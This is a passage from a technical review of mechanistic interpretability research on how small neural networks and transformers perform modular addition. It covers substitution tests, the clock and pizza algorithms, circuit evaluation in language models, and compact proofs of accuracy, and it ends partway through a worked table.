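With cosine weights, a neuron's preactivation varies smoothly from pair to pair, but with square waves of height 1, it can only be −2, 0 or 2. The neuron's output then depends on two yes-or-no conditions. It is 2 if both numbers fall in the positive halves of their waves, which happens for about a quarter of pairs, and 0 otherwise.

Swaroop also built the untrained ReLU networks of the previous section with square waves. The first column of results repeats the cosine figures for comparison:

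| Neurons | Cosine inputs, cosine outputs | Square inputs, cosine outputs | Square inputs, square outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 13.2% | 19.4% | 14.2% |
| 64 | 36.5% | 44.5% | 33.1% |
| 128 | 74.8% | 79.7% | 65.1% |
| 256 | 97.9% | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| 512 | 99.99% | 100% | 99.9% |

The best combination is square-wave inputs with cosine outputs, which is also the one the trained networks resemble. Swaroop explains the order by the signal-to-noise ratio per neuron, which is the average contribution to the right answer divided by its standard deviation. The ratio is 0.30 for square inputs and cosine outputs (0.203 divided by 0.68), 0.28 for cosines throughout, and 0.26 for square waves throughout. This matches the order in the table from 64 neurons upward.

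For squaring neurons, the same calculation reverses the order of the first two shapes, with a ratio of 0.44 for square-wave inputs and 0.49 for cosine inputs. Each activation function therefore works best with the shape that training tends to produce. This hints at a link, but the ratios assume random phases, and trained networks do better than random phases.

### Replacing the learned weights

For the substitution test, Swaroop replaced every neuron in a trained network, including the unstructured ones. He kept only each neuron's main frequency and three phases, one for each list of weights. He set all amplitudes to 1 and all biases (constants added to the preactivations) to 0.

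In networks trained on correct sums, square-wave inputs and cosine inputs both gave about 99.9% accuracy on unseen pairs, as long as the outputs were cosines. The test confirms that the frequencies and phases are enough to add, but it doesn't show which input shape is right, so a researcher who tried only cosines would have had no reason to suspect that the weights had plateaus.

A description can still fail the test. Swaroop trained networks with tanh, an S-shaped activation function that treats positive and negative inputs symmetrically. About 251 of their 256 neurons were structured, more than with ReLU, and their output phases either equaled the sum of the input phases or were half a turn away from it. The trained networks were 99.6% accurate, but after replacement they scored 0.8%, slightly worse than guessing. Swaroop doesn't explain this drop, but the missing biases are a likely reason.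 Tanh is an odd function, like the cube in He and colleagues' experiment, so without a bias it cannot produce a wave in a + b. With a bias it can, and the sign of the bias determines whether the wave is half a turn off. If so, the formula described the waves well but omitted constants the networks needed.

### Networks trained on wrong answers

Swaroop also trained networks on data in which up to 30% of the answers were wrong. At 30%, a network has to memorize about 850 false sums along with about 2,000 true ones. It succeeds, but it gets almost every unseen sum wrong. Replacing its weights with ideal waves changes this dramatically. The table gives the accuracy on unseen sums, with cosine outputs in both replacements:

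| Network | Original | Cosine inputs | Square-wave inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained, no wrong answers | 99.98% | about 99.9% | about 99.9% |
| Fully trained, 20% wrong | 5.2% | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| Fully trained, 25% wrong | 1.2% | 96.7% | 97.4% |
| Fully trained, 30% wrong | 0.40% | 94.3% | 95.8% |
| Just after memorizing, no wrong answers | 0.00% | 81.0% | 85.2% |
| Just after memorizing, 30% wrong | 0.10% | 61.4% | 67.6% |

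The last two rows come from snapshots taken when the networks first got 99% of their training examples right. Square waves do better than cosines in these snapshots, but they have the same advantage in networks built from scratch, so this is weak evidence about the shape of the learned weights.

The originals with the lowest scores do worse than guessing, which would get 1.03%. This may be because each answer occurs in the addition table only once with each first number and once with each second number. If all the training answers are correct, the right answer to an unseen sum has therefore never appeared in training with either of its numbers. A network that favors answers it has seen with those numbers will systematically miss the right one.

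Swaroop took the output phases from the learned output weights instead of setting them by the phase-sum rule. Imposing the rule could itself have supplied the ability to add, because a network of 256 neurons with random phases gets about 98% of sums right when its output phases follow the rule. As a control, Swaroop applied the same replacement procedure to networks with random weights, and they got about 1 in 97 sums right, the same as guessing. The information needed to add must therefore come from the trained weights.

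In the ReLU networks that had just memorized correct sums, no neurons were structured. The average periodicity score was 2.57, barely above the 2.4 for random weights, which implies that the best cosine explained only about 11% of the variance in a typical neuron's input weights. Only 16% of neurons had the same main frequency in all three lists of weights.

The replacements are also poor copies of what the networks do. In the fully trained networks with 30% wrong answers, the original is right on 0.40% of unseen sums and the square-wave version is wrong on 4.2%. The two can therefore agree on at most 4.6% of unseen sums, even if they give identical answers wherever both are wrong. The square-wave version adds very accurately, but it is a very poor description of the original if judged by the share of inputs it covers.

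Swaroop also tested a closer copy that keeps each neuron's learned amplitudes and bias. This made little difference in the fully trained networks. In the networks that had just memorized correct sums, it lowered the square-wave version's accuracy from 85% to 55%, closer to the original's score of zero. Much of the square-wave version's accuracy in those networks therefore depends on leaving out parts of the original.

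### Present in the weights, absent from the answers

Swaroop concludes that grokking, the delayed jump in accuracy, sharpens a correct algorithm that is already present rather than discovering it. The control supports this if "algorithm" means a set of frequencies and phases that would be enough to perform addition, but not if it means the computation that produces the network's answers, because just after memorization the network gets almost no unseen sums right.

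The replacement results also have a more modest explanation. Even with 30% of the answers wrong, most of the training examples obey the rule, and learning them leaves traces in the weights. Someone who already knows that addition suits waves of a single frequency could use those traces to reconstruct the rule, even if the network had not yet done so. Random weights would fail the test under this explanation too, because they contain no traces of the examples.

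*To grok or not to grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) gives clear evidence that a network uses its wave-like weights to add. The researchers trained a network of 500 squaring neurons on sums with 35% of the answers wrong. Without weight decay, the network memorized the wrong answers and still got nearly all unseen sums right. The researchers then removed whole neurons. Removing the least periodic ones first destroyed the memorized errors while accuracy on unseen sums stayed high. Removing the most periodic ones first had the opposite effect. Because the remaining neurons kept their learned weights, this is better evidence of a working mechanism than a network rebuilt from idealized waves.

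ReLU networks do not divide so neatly. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* reports that removing neurons from them helped much less than filtering every neuron. The filter finds the strongest frequency in a neuron's output weights and keeps only that frequency in both its output and input weights. Wide networks filtered this way got almost all unseen sums right, even with as many as 80% of the training answers wrong. A network built from only what the filter removed kept most of the memorized wrong answers and did poorly on unseen sums.

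This is the best evidence that the weights contain both the waves and the memorized answers, mostly in the same neurons. However, the outputs of the two networks do not add up to the original's, because applying ReLU to a sum can give a different result from applying it to each part and then adding. If the wave contributes 3 to a preactivation and the residual contributes −2, the original neuron outputs 1, while the neurons in the separate networks output 3 and 0, which add up to 3. The filter also relies on prior knowledge of the task, as acknowledged in the paper.

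A fair description of a ReLU network trained on many wrong answers must therefore cover both parts and how they interact. The waves alone describe a network that could have come from training on cleaner data.

### Circuits that outperform language models

A similar problem arises in language models. To test a proposed circuit, researchers often keep its components and replace the activity of all the others, for instance with averages over many prompts. They then score the circuit on a scale where 0 is the performance with every component replaced and 1 is the full model's performance. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) notes that a circuit can score above 1 if it outperforms the full model. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a circuit for one kind of misleading sentence scored 3.48,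 so its preference between two continuations was about three and a half times as strong as the model's. A circuit for another kind, found with the same method, scored 0.20.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether such circuits reproduce a model's mistakes. One task gives GPT-2 small, an early language model, a sentence with two names, one of which appears twice. The right continuation is the name that appears once. When the researchers replaced the components outside each circuit with averages, four circuits agreed with the model on at least 97% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11% to 42% of those it got wrong. Because there were only two names to choose from, a circuit that disagreed with the model on an error gave the right answer. The gap remained when the researchers compared the errors with correct answers that the model had chosen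 by equally narrow margins.

Zhang and colleagues then searched the model's attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, for the missing causes of the errors. They started from a circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand and restored heads at 63 additional combinations of head and position. On new prompts, the share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14% to 75%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. This improvement would barely have changed an overall agreement score, because the model made just 225 errors on these 26,000 prompts. A circuit could miss every one of them and still agree with the model 99% of the time.

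## Transformers that add on a circle: competing formulas for one task

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, keeps a list of values for each item (token) in its input. Attention heads move information between these lists, and an MLP then processes each list separately. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small transformer adds modulo 113, and much of the later research on the task starts from their account.

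The network reads three tokens, a, b and an equals sign, and gives its answer at the equals sign. It has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of a and b, and first memorized them. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the other sums right.

### Adding by rotation

The account has four steps:

1. The embedding places each number on several circles. On the circle of frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, so its coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa).
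2. Attention and the MLP turn the coordinates of a and b into those of their sum. They use the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching one for the sine.
3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights turn the result into cos(w(a + b − c)), which peaks at the right answer.
4. The waves from the different circles add up to the logits.

The second step is the difficult one because it multiplies a value that depends on a by a value that depends on b, which weighted sums alone cannot do. The third step needs only a weighted sum, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each answer.

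The network uses only five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. These are enough to rule out wrong answers that score almost as well as the right one at a single frequency. For example, an answer that is off by 8 gets 99.8% of the full score at frequency 14 but −99% at frequency 35. With the five frequencies weighted equally, that wrong answer scores 1.4 in total, compared with 5 for the right answer.

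### What five frequencies account for

These waves describe some parts of the network more completely than others. The embedding has substantial weight at only six frequencies, and the later parts of the network use five of them. The weights from the neurons to the logits are almost pure waves at those five frequencies, with a remainder less than 0.55% of the size of the whole. A sum of five waves in a + b − c, with one fitted coefficient each, explains 95% of the variance in more than 1.4 million logits.

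The neurons fit less closely. Nanda and colleagues approximated each neuron's output using waves of a single frequency in a and b, and products of those waves. This explained more than 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons.

The researchers then replaced or removed parts of the network and measured its loss. For comparison, giving every answer equal probability produces a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
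|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the outputs of the 433 neurons with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the waves in a + b at the five frequencies in the neurons' outputs | 0.55 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 0.72 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the logits with the five fitted waves | 0.47 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the parts of the neurons' outputs that the five frequencies are read from | 5.27 |

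The last row is the most informative. Without these five frequencies, the network does worse than guessing, so it depends on them. The improvements in the middle rows are weaker evidence, because a formula that always peaks at the right answer gives a low loss when it replaces any network's logits, however that network reaches its answers.

Four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights used three or four frequencies each, and removing those frequencies again made them worse than guessing. Nanda and colleagues found some version of the algorithm in every network that they trained with weight decay and that learned to generalize. One network, trained on 80% of the pairs, got more than 99.95% of unseen sums right using only two frequencies, but the waves in a + b − c explained just 64% of the variance in its logits.

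The researchers also used the five frequencies to track the network through training. For about the first 1,400 passes, it memorized the training examples. Between then and pass 9,400, it still failed on unseen sums, but removing the five frequencies from its logits increasingly hurt its performance on the training examples. This supports Swaroop's view that the waves form before accuracy jumps. It is better evidence than Swaroop's rebuilt networks because here the network was already using the waves for some of its answers. The jump came while weight decay was removing what was left of the memorized table.

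### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this algorithm the clock and asked whether similar networks always learn it. They trained two versions of a one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, in which each head learns how much weight to give each token, and the other had constant attention, which always gives both numbers the same weight and so cannot multiply. Both versions learned the task perfectly.

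With constant attention, the MLP receives a combination of a and b in which both count equally. On a circle, that amounts to the midpoint between the two numbers:

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2)

½(sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) sin(w(a + b)/2)

All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the center. The lines for different sums divide the disc into slices, hence the name "pizza". To find the right slice, the network has to double the angle from w(a + b)/2 to w(a + b). It can do this without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and ReLU neurons can compute absolute values.

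The two algorithms give different formulas for the score of an answer c:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

Both formulas peak at the right answer. The pizza formula's peak shrinks as a and b move apart on the circle. It vanishes when they are exactly opposite, because their midpoint is then the center of the circle, whatever their sum. The squaring network of He and colleagues used the same input weights for both numbers, and its formula contained the square of this shrinking factor.

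### One sum under both formulas

Take 30 + 4 modulo 59, which is 34, and compare it with 17 + 17, which has the same answer. Zhong and colleagues' constant-attention network had three main circles, with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. At frequency 17, the numbers 30 and 4 are 17 × 26/59 = 7.49 turns apart, which puts them on almost exactly opposite sides of the circle. The table gives each circle's contribution to the right answer, with the circles weighted equally:

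| | 17 + 17, either formula | 30 + 4, clock | 30 + 4, pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 17 | 1 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Frequency 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Frequency 44 | 1 | 1 | 0.34 |
| Total for the right answer | 3 | 3 | 0.90 |
| Total for the best wrong answer | 1.94 | 1.94 | 0.82 |
| Margin | 1.06 | 1.06 | 0.07 |

The clock treats the two sums identically. The pizza still gets 30 + 4 right, but only by a small margin, and it relies on the other two circles to do so.

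This is also why a lower loss after substitution cannot establish which formula is correct. If a researcher replaced a pizza network's logits with the clock formula, the margin for 30 + 4 would grow about fourteenfold, and the result would seem to confirm the wrong description.

The trained network partly compensated for opposite pairs by giving each main circle a partner at twice the frequency. The partner contributes −cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c)). For 30 + 4 and the partner of the frequency-17 circle, the first factor is 0.999, so the partner supplies what the main circle lacks. For 17 + 17 it is −1, so the partner works against the right answer. On their own, the three partner circles got only 16.7% of sums right. Removing them lowered accuracy from 100% to 99.7% in the finished network, and from 99.7% to 97.9% in a network at an earlier stage of training. Zhong and colleagues suspect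 that the partners help early in training and that weight decay later makes them almost redundant.

### Telling the two apart

To compare the formulas, the researchers reduced the constant-attention network's embedding to a single circle. The pizza formula then explained more than 99% of the variance in the logits, and the clock formula about 75%.

A perfect pizza would produce nearly the same figure, so that 75% does not necessarily mean the network is a clock with some noise. The factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| averages 2/π, and its square averages ½, so the best-scaled clock formula explains (2/π)²/½ = 8/π², or 81%, of an exact pizza's variance. A cosine fitted to a square wave also explains 81%, and in both cases the error has a regular pattern that R² alone would not reveal.

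The network's mistakes showed this pattern. With one circle left, it got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. The accuracy of the network with learned attention did not depend on a − b in this way.

Zhong and colleagues turned these differences into two measures:

- *Gradient symmetricity* compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and of b. If the network uses only the sum of the embeddings, as a pizza does, the two responses are identical and the score is 1. It was 0.99 with constant attention and 0.33 with learned attention.
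- *Distance irrelevance* is the typical spread of the right answer's logit among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by its spread over all pairs. A score near 0 means that the difference determines the logit. The scores were 0.17 and 0.85.

The researchers then trained many networks with attention partway between constant and learned. Most of those with clean circles looked like one algorithm or the other, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to use the clock algorithm. After several tries, the researchers also trained a transformer with fully learned attention that used the pizza algorithm, at a width of 1,024 instead of the usual 128. The type of attention therefore does not determine the algorithm, and some networks may run both at once on different circles.

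These results cover only a minority of the networks. To count as circular, a network had to have nearly pure waves as the main components of its embedding. This criterion was met by 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, although all had reached 100% accuracy on unseen sums. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along a line or a tangled three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left them for later work.

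### A template that covers both

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* proposes that clocks, pizzas and ordinary MLPs all carry out the same algorithm. It starts from the simple neuron in the first section, which has one frequency and obeys the phase-sum rule.

Neurons of different frequencies look unrelated when plotted, so the paper reorders the numbers to make them comparable. For a prime modulus, it finds the step d for which f × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by the modulus, where f is the neuron's frequency. For frequency 17 modulo 59, d is 7, since 17 × 7 = 119 = 2 × 59 + 1. Listing the numbers in steps of 7 (0, 7, 14, 21 and so on) turns the neuron's 17 waves into one. After this reordering, sample neurons from an MLP and from Zhong and colleagues' clock and pizza networks all look alike.

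The remapping also shows which numbers a neuron treats as similar. At frequency 17, a wave that peaks at 34 is almost as high at 27 and 41, which are one step away. The paper calls such a run of neighbors an approximate coset. Here are the five numbers closest to 34 on each of the pizza network's main circles:

| Frequency | Step | Nearest numbers to 34 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 7 | 20, 27, 34, 41, 48 |
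| 3 | 20 | 53, 14, 34, 54, 15 |
| 44 | 4 (in reverse) | 26, 30, 34, 38, 42 |

Only 34 is in all three rows. The paper compares this to the Chinese remainder theorem, which can identify a number from its remainders when divided by several smaller numbers. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to use as divisors, so the network narrows down the answer with overlapping neighborhoods instead. The paper therefore calls the algorithm the approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

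### Why about log n frequencies are enough

Each extra frequency makes it less likely that some wrong answer is close to the right one on every circle. The paper estimates how many a network needs if it draws m frequencies at random and weights them equally. The right answer then scores m. With probability at least ρ, it beats every wrong answer by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

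where n is the modulus. For even odds (ρ = ½) and a margin of about 16% of the maximum (δ = π/e³), this simplifies to m > ln n. That gives 4.1 for n = 59 and 4.7 for n = 113. The pizza network had three main circles, and Nanda and colleagues' five networks of the same design used three to five frequencies, so the estimate is about right.

The derivation is heuristic. It replaces each cosine with a parabola, which is accurate only near the peak, and then estimates what share of frequency choices would leave a wrong answer too close to the correct one. It also assumes that all neurons of one frequency together produce a clean wave in a + b − c, and it doesn't usefully estimate how many neurons that takes.

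In experiments, the number of frequencies grew roughly as log n, for moduli n up to 4,999 in MLPs and 4,013 in transformers. The researchers also changed the learning rate and weight decay as the modulus grew. They note that such settings can affect the number of frequencies, so the modulus may not be the only cause of the trend.

MLPs with one-hot inputs and a single hidden layer are an exception. They use about n/2 frequencies, as Gromov's did. Adding an embedding or a second hidden layer reduces this to a handful, and the paper does not explain why.

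### Fits and substitutions by depth

The paper tests the simple-neuron model on networks with one to four layers of 1,024 neurons, over a grid of learning rates and weight decays, with ten networks at each setting. The test replaces the neurons' preactivations with fitted waves. A setting passes only if all ten networks still get every sum right.

In MLPs, first-order waves (a wave in a plus a wave in b) are enough to describe the neurons in every layer. A first-layer neuron needs one frequency, while a neuron in a later layer needs a sum over all the frequencies in the first layer. Most settings passed. In transformers, first-order waves again fit the first layer very well, but many neurons in later layers also contain second-order waves, which depend on a + b. With these added, most settings passed again. Under a few settings, almost all second-layer neurons were first-order, so the mix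 of waves depends on training as well as depth.

The first-layer results are compatible with those of Nanda and colleagues, who needed products of waves to describe their neurons. They fitted the neurons' outputs after ReLU, whereas this paper fits the preactivations, and ReLU creates second-order waves from first-order ones.

In narrow one-layer networks, with 512 neurons, many neurons carry a weaker second frequency, and a sum of two waves matches them better than one. This effect fades as the width increases toward 16,384. In about a quarter of the MLPs the researchers trained on modulus 91, some neurons followed waves of half-integer frequency, which theories such as Gromov's rule out. These neurons seem to matter little, since deleting all four in one such group barely changed the network's accuracy.

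The paper also says it solves the puzzle of Zhong and colleagues' non-circular networks. Plotting two embedding components with different frequencies against each other produces a looping curve instead of a circle, which explains some of the strange plots. It does not obviously explain why so many networks failed the circularity test, because the test examines each component separately, and a pure wave of any frequency passes.

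### One algorithm, or a coarser description

The dispute became sharper when Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argued that the clock does not occur naturally at all. They looked at all the neurons of one frequency together. If each neuron has the same phase for a as for b, the preactivations of the whole group depend only on

(cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb))

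which is the pizza's disc. If the phases differ, the preactivations depend on all four coordinates separately and form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither case gives the clock's circle, on which pairs with the same sum share a point.

This must be true if neurons are simple, because first-order waves contain no wave in a + b. To check how well real networks match that assumption, the researchers examined a group of neurons with frequency 21 in the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed a disc. In hundreds of newly trained networks of each type, with both learned and constant attention, neurons tended to respond most strongly when a and b were equal or nearly equal.

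They also trained MLPs with no attention that receive the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. These networks form a torus, and on Zhong and colleagues' two measures they score as even more clock-like than transformers with learned attention. This is a serious problem for the original interpretation. Even if the clock formula describes a network's logits well, attention may not have multiplied anything, since an MLP with varied phases can produce the same scores.

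The evidence that the two kinds of transformer are the same is weaker. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared the networks with a statistical distance that is zero when two distributions match:

| Networks compared | Where neurons respond most | Distance irrelevance | Gradient symmetricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and learned attention | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Learned attention and side-by-side MLP | 0.17 | 1.10 | 1.24 |

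They describe the two kinds of attention as very close under all metrics, but in their own table they label the gap of 0.78 a very strong difference. The networks overlap on both older measures, so neither measure can classify every network, but the typical network with learned attention still differs from the typical one without it.

The attention heads in Nanda and colleagues' network suggest why both sides have a point. Suppose that a head copies v(a) from the first number and v(b) from the second. The weight on the first number closely follows ½ + s(a) − s(b), where s is a wave with an amplitude of nearly 0.3, and the second number gets the rest. The head's output is therefore

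½(v(a) + v(b)) + (s(a) − s(b))(v(a) − v(b))

The first part is the pizza's midpoint, and the second contains products of waves in a and b, which the clock needs. Constant attention removes the second part, while learned attention keeps both. Two of the four heads had opposite wave patterns and copied nearly the same information, so their products canceled, but the other two did multiply. In line with this, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that some first-layer neurons in transformers with learned attention mix first-order and second-order waves, and call attention a "weak non-linearity".

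In the workshop abstract *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) take a position closer to this. They say the clock and the pizza "are not distinct", but also that both kinds of transformer contain both elements, with pizza-like neurons in the first layer and clock-like waves in later layers and in the logits.

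Part of the disagreement is about the word "algorithm". Zhong and colleagues use it for what happens on one circle, and the *Universal Abstract Algorithm* paper uses it for the strategy of the whole network. That paper compares its template to breadth-first search, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the data in a queue or a linked list. By that standard, clocks and pizzas can be two versions of one algorithm.

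However, the template is so broad that it rules out little. The paper proves that simple neurons respond only on approximate cosets, but it acknowledges that any sinusoidal function would satisfy the theorem, so almost any network that adds with a few single-frequency neurons will fit. The template also leaves out what separates the formulas in the 30 + 4 example. Predicting which sums a damaged network would get wrong requires knowing about the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|.

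The reference to the Chinese remainder theorem could have made the claim more specific. If networks worked by remainders, they should favor frequencies that share a factor with the modulus, because these sort the numbers into exact groups. With modulus 66, they did. But across 100,000 MLPs with modulus 91, which is 7 × 13, all frequencies were about equally common, as they were with the prime modulus 89. There is good evidence that a few frequencies suffice and that first-layer preactivations are mostly first-order, but calling the result one algorithm is mainly a choice to describe the networks in less detail.

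Later papers do not all use the new description. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still describes modular addition as fully reverse-engineered, in terms of rotations on a circle, and extends that account to multiplication, for which Gromov had no formula. When the numbers are listed in their usual order, networks that multiply seem to use all frequencies at once. But modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of a single base, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. Modulo 7 with base 3, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the paper orders the numbers by exponent, the embedding has only a few frequencies and the neurons form clear groups, as they do for addition.

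## Neurons that approximate an integral, checked by proof

The accounts of modular addition in transformers describe the waves that enter and leave the MLP. In between, a pizza network's neurons have to turn waves at the angle w(a + b)/2 into waves at w(a + b). Zhong and colleagues ran the MLP on every pair of numbers and confirmed that it doubles the angle. But any MLP with the right outputs would pass that check, so the check doesn't explain how hundreds of neurons together double the angle.

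*Modular addition without black-boxes*, by Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, offers an explanation. The researchers held it to a stricter standard than a good fit, requiring that it let them prove something about the MLP with far less computation than trying every input.

### Proofs as a test of understanding

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed this standard in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. A compact proof shows that a particular network gets at least some share b of its inputs right. It consists of a program that calculates b from the network's weights and a mathematical argument, written once, that the program's result never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The argument is short compared with the calculation, so the number of arithmetic operations the program performs serves as the length of the proof.

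A lower bound on a network's accuracy can be proved in two ways without understanding how the network works. Running it on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation, while the bound "at least 0%" needs no computation and is useless. An explanation is valuable if it makes possible a proof that takes much less computation than running every input and gives a bound well above 0%.

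Where the explanation leaves something out, the proof must allow for the worst case, which Gross and colleagues call "pessimal ablation". Ordinary ablation sets the unexplained parts of a network to zero or to their average, while pessimal ablation sets them to the values that would hurt the network's performance most.

A compact proof always applies to the original network, whereas a substitution test scores a rebuilt one. However, a lower bound on accuracy does not identify the inputs the network gets wrong, so a description could support a good proof and still fail to account for the network's errors.

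### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tested the idea on small transformers with one attention head and no MLP, which read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, and the networks averaged 99.92% accuracy over all 16.8 million possible sequences.

The head gives any number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and it copies the numbers it attends to into the logits. Given 50, 47, 20 and 3, it puts about 98% of its attention on 50. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of sequences.

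The researchers turned this account into 102 different proof strategies. Here are five of them, with averages over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Approximate operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Try only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat all sufficiently small numbers alike | 2 million | 70.2% |
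| The same, with a cruder way of adding up worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Also avoid multiplying out most of the weight matrices | 2 million | 28.3% |

The second proof works because attention takes a weighted average. If the network is correct on every sequence that contains only the largest number, the last number and copies of one other number, it is also correct on any sequence that mixes several of those other numbers. The third proof uses the fact that the head gives almost no attention to numbers well below the largest, so the proof can assume the worst about what the head copies from them without weakening its result much.

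The true accuracy is the same in every row. The proven figure falls because each shortcut discards information about the network, and the proof must use the worst case for whatever is missing. The researchers used their understanding of the network to shorten the proofs, so more understanding went with worse bounds overall. Within a single type of proof, the bounds were higher for networks whose attention followed the simple description more closely, but even in the clearest case this closeness explained only 41% of the variation between networks.

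The amount of computation saved grows quickly with the number of inputs. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, trying every sequence would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times as many as training the language model GPT-3 took. The second proof in the table still established an average accuracy of at least 88.4% in under two minutes.

### How small errors compound

The last row of the table shows the main obstacle to shorter proofs. The network's attention scores come from multiplying four weight matrices. Nearly all of the product follows the pattern above, in which each number scores about 7 points higher than the one below it (before the network rescales the scores). Removing the simplest patterns from each matrix leaves four remainders that look like noise. In the network the researchers studied most closely, the product of these remainders never changes the difference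 between two scores by more than 1.85 points, about a quarter of the gap between the scores of neighboring numbers.

Finding that figure requires multiplying out the matrices, which is exactly what a short proof has to avoid. The cheaper alternatives all give larger limits:

| Method | Largest possible effect, in points | In gaps between neighboring numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
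| Find how much the whole product can stretch a list of numbers | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Do this for each matrix and multiply the four results | 43 | 6 |
| Bound the differences within rows, one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the four matrices | 2,732 | 390 |

With a limit of 97 points, a proof cannot rule out that noise makes the network attend more to 36 than to 50. The limit in the last row is useless because the numbers 0 and 63 are only 63 gaps apart.

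The remainders behave much like noise. When the researchers replaced the entries with random values, the largest effect was about 1.3 points. Random errors mostly cancel when matrices multiply, but a worst-case proof has to cover the case where they all reinforce one another, unless the explanation gives a reason they can't. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks no short reason exists. They suggest that future work might settle for arguments about how noise typically behaves, which would give up certainty.

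### One rectangle per neuron

Yip and colleagues applied the same standard to a network with an MLP. They studied a one-layer transformer, with constant attention and 512 ReLU neurons, that adds modulo 59 using the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. In most neurons, a single frequency explains more than 96% of the variance in the preactivation and more than 98% of the variance in the output weights, and the two frequencies are almost always the same. The output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase, as the phase-sum rule requires when both numbers share an input phase.

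Take a neuron with phase φ. Constant attention averages its two input waves, which gives the preactivation

½cos(wa + φ) + ½cos(wb + φ) = cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(s + φ), where s = w(a + b)/2

The first factor is the same for every neuron of that frequency, so it can wait. Without it, the neuron contributes this much to the score of answer c:

ReLU[cos(s + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ)

The network adds up these contributions over neurons with many different phases. As their number grows, the sum approaches an integral over all phases from −π to π:

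∫ ReLU[cos(s + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(2s − wc)

Since 2s = w(a + b), the right-hand side is the familiar wave (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c)). The identity takes four steps to prove:

1. Let θ = s + φ. The output wave becomes cos(2θ + wc − 2s). Shifting the range of integration changes nothing, because everything repeats after a full turn.
2. ReLU removes the half of the circle where cos θ is negative, leaving the range from −π/2 to π/2.
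3. Expand the output wave into cos 2θ cos(wc − 2s) − sin 2θ sin(wc − 2s). The second part is antisymmetric in θ, so it integrates to zero.
4. What remains is cos(wc − 2s) times the integral of cos θ cos 2θ from −π/2 to π/2. Since cos θ cos 2θ = ½(cos θ + cos 3θ), that integral is ½(2 − 2/3) = 2/3.

When the factor cos(w(a − b)/2) is negative, it flips the wave inside the ReLU. Shifting φ by half a turn flips the wave back and changes 2φ by a full turn, which makes no difference to a cosine, so the integral doesn't depend on the factor's sign. The complete score is therefore (2/3)|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the pizza formula.

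A real network has a limited number of neurons, so it can only approximate the integral. Each neuron acts as one rectangle under the curve, with a height given by the curve at the neuron's phase and a width given by the strength of the neuron's weights. Suppose that there are 12 equally strong neurons with phases 30° apart, that s = 0, and that c is the right answer. Each rectangle is then 30° wide, or 0.524 radians:

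| Phase φ | ReLU output | Output weight | Height | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −60° | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.13 |
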